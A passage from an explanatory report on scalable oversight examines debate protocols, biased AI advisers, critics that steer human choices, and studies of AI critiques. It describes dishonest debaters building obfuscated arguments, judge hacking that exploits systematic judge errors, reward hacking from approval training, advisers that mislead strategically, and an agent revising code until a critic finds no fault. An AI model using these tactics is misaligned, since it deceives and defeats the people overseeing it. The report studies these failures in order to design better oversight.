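Splitting arguments this way creates a new opportunity to cheat, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated-arguments problem. In *Debate update* (2020), they describe running debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They had changed the rules to stop several tricks, such as evasive and ambiguous answers, but dishonest debaters could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

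Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, an enormous product of two primes. An honest debater can show with a quick test that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning where the factors are, and finding that out is extremely hard. A judge might see through this example, because a search for factors looks very different from an ordinary proof. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

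In their simple recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then assumes this claim, adds another of the same kind, and continues. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such claims will be false, and a debater can easily argue from five false claims to a false conclusion. The debater does not know which claims are false, so cannot reveal them.

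Suppose A's advocate claims that A's payment code never refunds an order twice. The code has 1,000 possible paths, and the advocate splits the claim into ten parts covering 100 paths each. It can split each part into ten again, and then once more, until each part covers a single path. B's advocate has seen thousands of similar programs and correctly believes that one path is faulty, but it can't say which one or explain its hunch to the manager. If it has to choose one part to dispute at each split, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the faulty path after three guesses. The manager will almost certainly read a sound piece of code and rule for A.

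The manager can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can also depend on many steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw if it had one. The argument must therefore either be short enough to search or fail only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Making the claimant find the error

The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shifts the burden of finding the error to the side that makes the argument. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part for which it thinks the estimator's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that part until they reach a claim that the judge can decide. In this last round, the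 prover receives

s × (v − p).

Here p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and v is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 if not. The sign s is +1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover gains smaller amounts by correctly predicting how the estimator will contradict its own previous probabilities.

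In the payment example, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 10% chance of containing the fault, then each tenth of the chosen part a 1% chance, and then each single path a 0.1% chance. The prover will probably end up on a sound path, where it gains only 1 − 0.999, or 0.001. It would also receive a payment at the start if the estimator agreed with its overall claim, but here the estimator predicts that the code is faulty. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument that neither side can check.

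The drawback is that an estimator can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. To rule this out, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning that if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. When a claim requires all ten of its parts to be true, a 10% doubt about each can add up to certainty that the claim is false, so ρ is 10. A claim that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

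Over d rounds, an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer its parts is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that answers a fraction g of questions correctly can average at most g/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. The estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, so provers must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

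If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. That is a reasonable way to fail when a mistake could do serious harm. Even if A's payment code were sound, its advocate would need overlapping evidence, such as many tests that together make a double refund unlikely even when a few are unreliable. When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other researchers, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

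The first version of the proof also defined stability wrongly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they have since designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. The older guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it gives little assurance to a manager choosing a single pipeline. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the new protocol, which gives a guarantee for each question. One side splits its claim into parts. The other side either wins by showing that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, or picks one part to dispute.

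Their example about published papers works equally well with tickets. Suppose A's advocate claims that A treated most of 300 hard tickets properly, and lists 200 that it says support this. If the claim is false, at least 50 of the 200 were mishandled, so B's advocate has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie by picking one at random, even if it cannot tell which were mishandled. If A's advocate lists only 151 tickets, a single mistake would overturn the claim, and B's advocate wins by pointing this out.

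With d levels of argument, each debate has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, and the manager would need 191 debates, each with its own ruling, for a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts. This may be acceptable in training, which uses many debates anyway, but it is a lot of work for a manager making one decision. The proofs also assume the judge's rulings are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they still want to solve.

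### Advisers who want to influence the choice

Someone who trains debaters can choose to reward them only for winning. A retailer that buys advice from outside vendors has less control over their incentives, because each vendor may care about which pipeline the retailer deploys. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study when several biased advisers like these can serve a user as well as one adviser that fully shares the user's goals.

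Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to adviser i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. In words, some weighted average of the advisers' interests must come within ε of the user's, apart from a constant. No single adviser has to come close. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour the drugs of the company that made them. Every drug has one maker, so if all the companies take part, their biases cancel in the average.

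### Two vendors with opposite biases

Suppose the manager thinks that A either closes hard tickets early or handles them properly, and that the two are equally likely. The vendors of A and B each supply an adviser that knows which is true. Both vendors want refunds to go well, but each adds 0.2 to the value of its own pipeline and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's.

| Outcome | Retailer | A's vendor | B's vendor | Vendors' average |
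|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy A, which closes hard tickets early | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Deploy A, which treats hard tickets properly | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Deploy B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average matches the retailer's values exactly, so ε is 0, although each vendor prefers its own pipeline regardless of the facts. Without advice, the manager would pick B and get 0.70, because A is worth only 0.65 on average. A manager who knew the facts would pick the better pipeline each time and average 0.75.

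A's vendor would not provide this if it were the only adviser. Its best plan is to recommend A whenever A is sound, and half the time when it isn't. When the vendor recommends A, there is then a two-thirds chance that A is sound, which makes A worth 0.70, just enough for the manager to accept it. A's vendor averages 0.80, while the manager still gets 0.70.

B's vendor averages 0.60 under this plan. It could raise its average to 0.75 by building an adviser that reveals the truth, which would lower the average of A's vendor from 0.80 to 0.75. The retailer's gain is the average of the two changes, (0.15 − 0.05)/2, or 0.05. So whenever the truth would help the retailer, it would also help at least one vendor, who then has a reason to reveal it.

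Collina and colleagues prove three results of this kind, all about Nash equilibria, in which no vendor can gain by changing only its own adviser.

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action, the user gets within 2ε of what that adviser would provide.
- If such an adviser could only give the user a rough estimate of each action's value, the user can still come close to the best result. The user must report their beliefs honestly and choose at random in a way that favours better options. The guarantee also requires that the user's and advisers' information overlap enough for each to make the other less valuable.
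- If the user tests every adviser and then relies only on the best one, the user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. This needs no assumption about how much that adviser could teach them.

### When the vendors share a bias

Now suppose both vendors earn money from model calls, and A makes ten paid calls per ticket while B makes two. Both vendors add 0.2 to the value of A and subtract 0.2 from the value of B, so every weighted average of their interests has the same bias. The constant c cannot remove it, because it shifts the values of both pipelines equally. The smallest possible ε is therefore 0.2, and the first theorem guarantees the manager only 0.75 − 0.40, or 0.35. Even choosing the worse pipeline every time would give 0.60, so the guarantee is worthless. (Letting the weights add up to less than 1 lowers ε to 0.12 and raises the guarantee to 0.51,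 which is still worthless.)

The manager can lose out in this case. One vendor can recommend A in half the cases where A is unsound, as before, while the other says nothing. Both vendors average 0.80, the most any advice could bring them, so neither has a reason to change. The manager gets 0.70, the same as with no advice, and deploys the early closer a quarter of the time. Truthful advice from both vendors would also be an equilibrium, since neither could hide what the other revealed, but both would earn less.

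Adding more vendors that sell model calls would not help. The retailer would do better to find an adviser with the opposite bias, perhaps by paying one a share of the savings on calls. If the new adviser's bias were as strong as the vendors', giving that adviser half the total weight would satisfy the condition exactly. The manager would not need to work out the weights, because the theorems require only that they exist.

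Collina and colleagues tested how easily a group of advisers might meet the condition by comparing 100 rewordings of one prompt. The best weighted average of the resulting judgments had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on moral scenarios, and 71% less on film ratings. On the films, a simple average did worse than the best single version, so the gain there did not come simply from errors cancelling out. These are average errors, while the theorems require a close match for every action and every state of the facts. Rewording a prompt also provides little evidence about the effect of a commercial interest that all vendors share.

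The theorems assume that each vendor commits to an adviser whose behaviour stays fixed, and that the user knows how it behaves. A deployed model with fixed weights comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a model that remembers past conversations and adapts may not. The theorems also assume that the vendors respond to each other. If each ignored its rival in the opposite-bias example, A's vendor would keep its misleading plan and B's vendor would say nothing, leaving the manager at 0.70 even though the biases cancel. In a similar courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, a judge gets 5/3 instead of the possible 2 because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer ignore each other.

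The user must also draw the right conclusion from what each adviser says, which is hard for a manager who doesn't know how often A's vendor recommends an unsound pipeline. Testing the advisers and keeping the best one is easier, but the retailer must then measure how well refunds go under each adviser's recommendations. If it does this by counting closed tickets, an adviser that recommends the pipeline that closes tickets early will probably win the contract.

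## The view that the aid becomes the hidden optimizer

On the third view, any aid can become a hidden optimizer, pushing the choice toward whatever its makers or buyers rewarded while the manager believes the choice is their own. The retailer picked its adviser by counting closed tickets, and the adviser won the contract by recommending the early closer. The faulty measure behind the search therefore also shaped the advice, without the adviser having to lie or collude.

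No single work makes the whole argument, but various authors have defended most of its parts. The manager cannot inspect the 16 finalists, so they rely on a critic, a difference report or a debate. The aid determines which flaws the manager hears about, which differences seem to matter and which pipelines look alike. Whatever shaped the aid, such as its training or the retailer's reasons for buying it, therefore also shapes the manager's choice. The manager could check the aid with a second aid, but would then have to check that one too, and so on until a person can verify something directly.

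### What the manager hears about

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, several of which apply to the refunds manager. The manager has too little attention to read thousands of transcripts and, even with plenty of time, would have too little expertise to follow the code. They propose amplifying human judgment, which is what an aid is supposed to do, but an aid that does this also selects what the person judges.

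Scientific peer review is similar, because the people who accept or reject papers rely on other people's critiques. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, took a paper that a conference had rejected after four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. They had ChatGPT 5.1 write a critique without a rating. Four other researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, although two of them also consulted the paper itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored all four near the borderline through its choice of issues and how it presented them.

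The agreement comes from only one paper and four raters, so it could be chance. If the explanation is right, though, an aid can steer a decision without recommending anything. Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a score or a recommendation, but the critique in their study already met that condition. The retailer could forbid its critic to rank pipelines, but the critic's report would still have to put something first, such as early closing or slow replies. A shorter report might steer the manager less, but it would leave out more evidence.

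Flaws that no report mentions are a bigger problem. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which models from eight different families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. Even together, the eight reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Nine AI adjudicators also decided whether to accept each submission. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Changing the reviews therefore changed the verdicts, but the figures don't show which reviews led to better decisions, because the conference may have been wrong in some cases.

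### Counting the choice in bits

Bits give a rough measure of how much of the choice is left to the manager. Narrowing a list of N equally likely candidates to n takes log₂(N/n) bits, so each bit halves the list. Choosing one pipeline from 1,000 takes about 9.97 bits. If the search cuts the 1,000 to 16, a critic cuts the 16 to two, and the manager picks one, then the search accounts for about 5.97 bits, the critic for three, and the manager for one.

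| Who narrows the list | Candidates | Bits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | 1,000 to 16 | 5.97 | 60% |
| The critic | 16 to 2 | 3 | 30% |
| The manager | 2 to 1 | 1 | 10% |

Without the critic, the manager would have chosen among all 16, which takes 4 bits. The critic has taken over three of them.

The critic may partly determine even the last bit. Suppose the critic also says which of the two it prefers, favouring each equally often, and the manager follows it 90% of the time. Someone who knew the critic's preference would then have only 0.47 bits left to learn about the manager's choice.

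The number of bits measures how far a critic narrows the choice, but not whether the narrowing does harm. Suppose four of the 16 finalists treat hard tickets properly. A critic that checked for early closing might offer the manager two of these, and either choice would be sound. A critic that judged pipelines by closed tickets might offer two that close tickets early. If a critic picked two pipelines at random, there would be a 55% chance that neither was sound. All three critics narrow 16 pipelines to two, which is 3 bits. The count also leaves out the retailer's decision to score pipelines by closed tickets, which was made before the list existed and influenced every pipeline on it.

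If the manager has a veto and can reject both pipelines and ask for the next two, all 16 are available again, and the critic controls only the order in which they appear. A manager who can recognize a sound pipeline will then find one. The power to reopen the search goes further, because the manager can order a new search that counts tickets closed early as failures, and this could do more good than any choice from the original list.

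Both powers depend on the manager noticing that something is wrong. If the critic offers two pipelines that close tickets early and reports only their speed, the manager has no reason to use either power.

### Where the checking has to end

The manager could ask another AI whether the critic's report is complete. Wang and colleagues tried something similar in a side test, in which ChatGPT checked its own critique of the rejected paper. ChatGPT inferred a rating of 8, whereas the four researchers who read the critique had given the paper a 5 or a 6. It also flagged no problems with the critique, although it had flagged problems in all four of the human reviews. This is again a single case, but it illustrates how a second aid may add little if it comes from the same model as the first.

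A checker from another developer might do better, but it would also leave things out, and the manager would need a third aid to find them. More checkers help only if the chain ends in something a person can verify. The UK's AI Security Institute describes methods of this kind as ways to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. A critic does this when it names a ticket that the manager can open, and a debate does it by narrowing a long argument to a single ticket. When a critic reports no flaws, the manager has no specific ticket to check.

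The person must also do the verifying. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which studied AI judges on code and logic, recommends finding out whether a judge uses a critique as an opportunity to verify or merely as testimony. A manager who reads that a pipeline closed nine tickets early, and rejects the pipeline without opening any of them, is relying on testimony, even if the report is true.

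A judge can also look at the right evidence and still decide wrongly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined 12 mistakes an AI judge made on logical-reasoning questions. Eleven came from the judge's errors in logic, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw.

### How a debater can exploit a judge's mistakes

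Mistakes like these become more dangerous if a debater can predict them. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata analyse judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors or biases. According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they argue that dishonest debaters could win if the judge's errors are systematic.

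In the refund debate, for example, suppose pipeline A treated 310 of the 400 test tickets properly. The manager judges 98% of the tickets correctly, but on the other eight sees A's needless request for documents as reasonable caution. A's advocate can count these eight as successes and claim 318. B's advocate can prove the claim false only by leading the manager to one of the eight, where the manager will rule for A, so B's advocate always loses. If the manager's errors were random instead of systematic, with the same 2% error rate, B's advocate would win about 98% of the time. If pipeline B treated 314 tickets properly, the eight misjudged tickets are enough to make A look better.

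Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They expect random errors to average out over the many debates used in training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. They don't know how low the systematic error would have to be. A manager who judges only one debate has to worry about random errors too, because they have no chance to average out.

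Debaters can also exploit judges' weaknesses that are unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 369 human judges and found that rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. Training that rewards approval can teach a debater whatever fools the judge, even if the debater has no plan to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report this effect with AI judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

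### Building an allowance for the judge's errors

Irving, one of the inventors of debate, describes a possible fix in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He treats the judge as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. In a debate, H answers questions only at the end of an argument. Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which ones. In the refund example, μ is the set of 400 tickets and ε is 2%.

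The side attacking a claim may then name a class of questions in advance and replace the judge's answers to them with its own. The class can include at most a share ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the side defending the claim can win only with an argument that survives an error rate of ε, wherever the errors fall.

B's advocate could use this rule to overturn the eight mistaken verdicts, and A's advocate could then defend a total of at most 310, the true figure. But if the manager had judged every ticket correctly, the rule would still let B's advocate overturn eight verdicts, and A's advocate could defend a total of only 302. The rule protects the retailer from false claims but also blocks some true ones.

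Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no known right answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that for some questions, a team of experts with more time could supply better answers. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little, though he admitted this was not ideal.

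Dai also pointed out that a small allowance could cover everything relevant to a narrow question. If 1% of tickets involve payments split over two cards, B's advocate could replace every verdict on those tickets. A's advocate could then prove nothing about how A handles such payments, even if A handles them perfectly.

The choice of μ is also a problem because skilled debaters may end their arguments on strange questions that people rarely face. A manager who is wrong about 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of these. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to find out how well people answer them.

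Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest using a jury, because judges with different weaknesses are harder to fool in the same way. They predict that a jury will fail if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues found this failure in panels made up of copies of one AI model. When most of the copies shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did not help. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also want researchers to test the worst case, because even a varied jury that does well on average could fail on the particular claims a debater can steer it towards.

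### When an aid gains nothing from being followed

An aid can influence a choice without optimizing it. For example, Drexler's rule scores advice by the result expected if the client follows it, so being persuasive does not raise a critic's score.

Drexler also suggests that advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and leave the trade-off to the client. The critic could show the manager five pipelines that differ in cost and in how many cases they send to employees. The manager would then contribute 2.32 bits to the choice instead of one, and could apply priorities that nobody had given the critic.

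This is a good answer to the fear that optimized advice must be manipulative, but it doesn't settle what counts as a good result. If the retailer scores the critic by closed tickets, the critic can recommend the pipeline that closes tickets early without exaggerating, because that pipeline does close the most tickets. Drexler acknowledges that removing the incentive to manipulate is not enough, and that avoiding options which meet an objective in a perverse way depends on the quality of the options and their assessment.

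Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would also avoid rewarding deception. In their version, both AIs choose what to argue for and may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. The judge can also punish a statement that the other side has exposed as misleading. This hope applies less well to the retailer's debate, because the manager assigns one AI to each pipeline, and the advocate for the worse pipeline can win only if the manager makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues also worried that a judge who learns that one of a debater's two arguments was misleading might still believe the other because it was emotionally convincing.

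The argument is weakest against an aid that nobody adjusts in response to the manager's choices. A simple program that lists every ticket on which two pipelines took different actions will miss some important differences, such as a rude reply that leads to the same refund. But it will miss the same kinds of difference every time, and it does not adapt to what the manager overlooks, so the retailer can study the gaps once and plan around them. A critic with fixed weights has some of the same advantage, provided its developer did not train it on human approval.

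Even if the critic never changes, a coding agent that can read its reports can keep revising its pipelines until the critic finds nothing wrong, whether or not the flaws are gone. The retailer should therefore not let the agent see the reports during the search.

The retailer can also reintroduce the pressure when it picks a critic, even without any training. If it tries eight critics and keeps the one the manager finds most convincing, it has applied 3 bits of selection for persuasiveness. It could instead use those 3 bits to select the critic that finds the most planted faults.

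## Do AI critiques improve what people choose?

If critiques help the refunds manager judge pipelines, people who receive them should make better choices, and not only by copying the critic. Most experiments have instead measured whether people find more flaws, which is easier to test.

### Finding more flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to criticize short summaries of stories and articles. They asked paid workers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit any of them. The workers with critiques listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

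Saunders and colleagues also checked whether the longer lists came from people accepting bad criticisms. They had people write some misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Workers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers of these summaries also judged the workers' other criticisms, and considered 71% valid when workers had critiques and 73% when they did not. The critiques therefore raised the number of valid criticisms per summary from 0.62 to 0.96 without making the criticisms much less reliable.

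Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested the same approach on computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

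CriticGPT's critiques also included invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more complete. People mostly helped by removing false claims, which is a modest contribution but requires checking the critique.

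In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one worker had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second workers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped. The 24% covers only answers it had flagged, which may have been worse to begin with, and a persuasive critique could have led some reviewers to give a lower rating than the answer deserved.

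### Why finding flaws is not the same as choosing

Suppose the manager has two pipelines, one sound and one with a serious flaw. Let d be the chance that the critic reports the flaw, and f the chance that it reports a convincing but false flaw in the sound pipeline. The manager picks the pipeline without a reported flaw, and tosses a coin if the critic faults both or neither. The chance of picking the sound one is then

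½ + (d − f)/2.

If d rises from 27% to 45%, as it did for the planted flaws in summaries, the manager's chance of choosing well rises by only nine percentage points. If f also rises by 18 points, that chance doesn't improve, even though the critic catches more flaws.

Saunders and colleagues first used a task in which a person compared answers with the help of critiques. They took the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the right answer. Critiques written by humans made a single person significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model brought small improvements that could have been noise, and the team dropped the task because it needed much more labelling to show an effect. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether critiques help people choose between candidates. It does not show that AI critiques fail to help, because the critic was a 2022 model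 and improvements in choosing are harder to detect than improvements in finding flaws.

False criticism can hurt a good option even when people know the subject well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) paired each of 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments and then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the resulting 3,000 ratings with those from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

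Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong, and the ratings of right answers fell further, by more than a point on average. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may infer that it is only plausible.

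What matters for choosing is how far the right answer stays ahead of the wrong one, which follows from their averages:

| Arguments shown | Lead of the right answer, social questions | Lead of the right answer, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

The right answers stayed ahead on average, but every kind of argument reduced their lead. Part of this is an effect of the scale, because high ratings have more room to fall than low ones. People also rated each answer separately rather than choosing one. Still, the result is a reason not to ask a critic to attack all 16 refund pipelines equally hard, because it will probably find something to criticize in each, and the good ones' ratings may fall the most.

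Saunders and colleagues required their model to criticize every summary, even a perfect one. Workers who saw its critiques rated model-written summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for workers who didn't. The lower ratings may reflect better judgment, or the critiques may just have made everything look worse. The retailer could find out which by giving its critic pipelines that experts already know to be sound and counting how often it produces a convincing complaint. That would estimate f, just as tests on pipelines with planted faults estimate d.

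### Which kinds of help people trust too much

How an aid presents its findings also affects whether people can use them without being misled. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked online workers to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. More careful raters had already settled whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers also built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning, and gives a verdict and a confidence level.

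The checker alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority. Leaving those sentences to the workers and accepting the checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

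The researchers then tested whether the checker could still help people with sentences that were hard for it. They ran ten experiments with separate groups averaging 72 people. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different part or arrangement of the checker's output. The table compares the main forms of help against working alone. "No clear change" means any difference was not statistically significant.

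| What people saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
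| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw both the checker's reasoning and its verdict were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the checker had judged correctly, the best result for any form of help. They also did worst when the checker was wrong, so overall they did not do significantly better than people working alone. A verdict with a confidence level also misled people when the checker was wrong, even though its stated confidence on those sentences was never above 62%. The verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, but the result was close enough to the threshold that a larger study might have found some.

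Overall accuracy rose significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when people saw the selected quotations along with the search results. With this help, people were right 79.3% of the time when the checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone, and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%. On these hard sentences, people with quotations did better than either people or the checker alone and still avoided most of the checker's mistakes, as restoring their judgment would require.

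Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, and used the majority votes. Combining these votes with the checker's verdicts on the easier sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practised workers without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations gave no detectable benefit, and people who saw the checker's full output were significantly less accurate than people working alone. A critic that helps a new refunds manager choose could therefore make the same manager's choices worse a year later.

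### The case for evidence without verdicts

These results support the view that an aid should supply evidence but not conclusions. Jain and colleagues connect their findings to "evaluative AI", Miller's (2023) proposal to build decision support around people's own hypotheses instead of recommendations.

The case for having the critic leave out its conclusion rests on a distinction between its two jobs, finding relevant material in a mass of data and interpreting it. Software is much better than a person at searching 400 transcripts, so the manager gains a great deal from the search. But the critic's interpretation can mislead the manager without the manager noticing. If the critic leaves out its conclusion, the manager can still use the material and has no verdict to adopt unchecked. The manager is then also less likely to repeat the critic's mistakes, so the two may do better together than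 either could alone.

For refund pipelines, the critic's report might include nine tickets that the top-scoring pipeline closed after asking for documents, the earlier messages in which customers had already sent those documents, and the relevant paragraph of the refund policy. The report would not rank the pipelines or call the behaviour a fault. The manager would decide whether this was an acceptable way to treat customers. A critic trained to predict the automatic score would be especially unreliable on that question.

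This approach also requires less trust in the critic, because software can check each quotation against the original record, as Jain and colleagues' system did with web pages. There is no similarly simple test for a conclusion. The approach is also easy to try, since the retailer only has to hide part of an existing critic's output.

The main objection is that a critic can mislead people through its choice of evidence. In the fact-checking study, raw search results made no difference but quotations chosen by the checker did, so people apparently benefited from the selection. The checker had no reason to favour one verdict, but a vendor's critic could quote only genuine tickets and still omit every ticket that the vendor's pipeline had closed early. The retailer could reduce this risk by adding randomly chosen tickets to the report, or by asking two vendors for evidence about the same pipeline.

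Withholding verdicts also has a drawback when the aid is much more accurate than the person. Across all the sentences, help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the checker alone. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some of the other forms of help worked better than quotations. If software can reliably establish that a pipeline paid a refund twice, the manager gains little by working it out again from the payment records. Evidence without verdicts suits questions where the critic is unreliable or where the answer depends on the retailer's values, and choosing between refund pipelines involves both kinds of question.

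### How far deference alone can go

An aided person can beat both the aid and their own unaided performance without checking anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions and otherwise accepts the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time. They will be right on

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86,

or 86% of the questions. The model alone would get 80%. If each question had four options and the person guessed when unsure, the person alone would get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. The pair beats both, and the person even overrules six of the model's 20 mistakes in every 100 questions. Yet the person has not examined a single one of the model's answers.

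The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to be wrong on questions the person knows as on the others. If the model instead answers all 30 of the questions the person knows correctly, its 80% overall accuracy means it gets 50 of the other 70 right, and the pair also scores 80%. This kind of teamwork therefore becomes less useful as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer.

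Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this strategy partly explains why people who could question a language model in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues did better on difficult tests than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions, they found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

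If cross-examination exposed the model's mistakes, we might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers. But people may also ask more when a question is hard, and hard questions produce more wrong answers anyway, so the pattern is consistent with simple deference but doesn't prove it. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on a reading test, where people may have contributed something beyond deference.

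The researchers then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answers.

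Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model's direct answer was wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a person answered correctly despite a wrong direct answer. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people checked what the model told them by drawing out contradictions, or used it to piece together the answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

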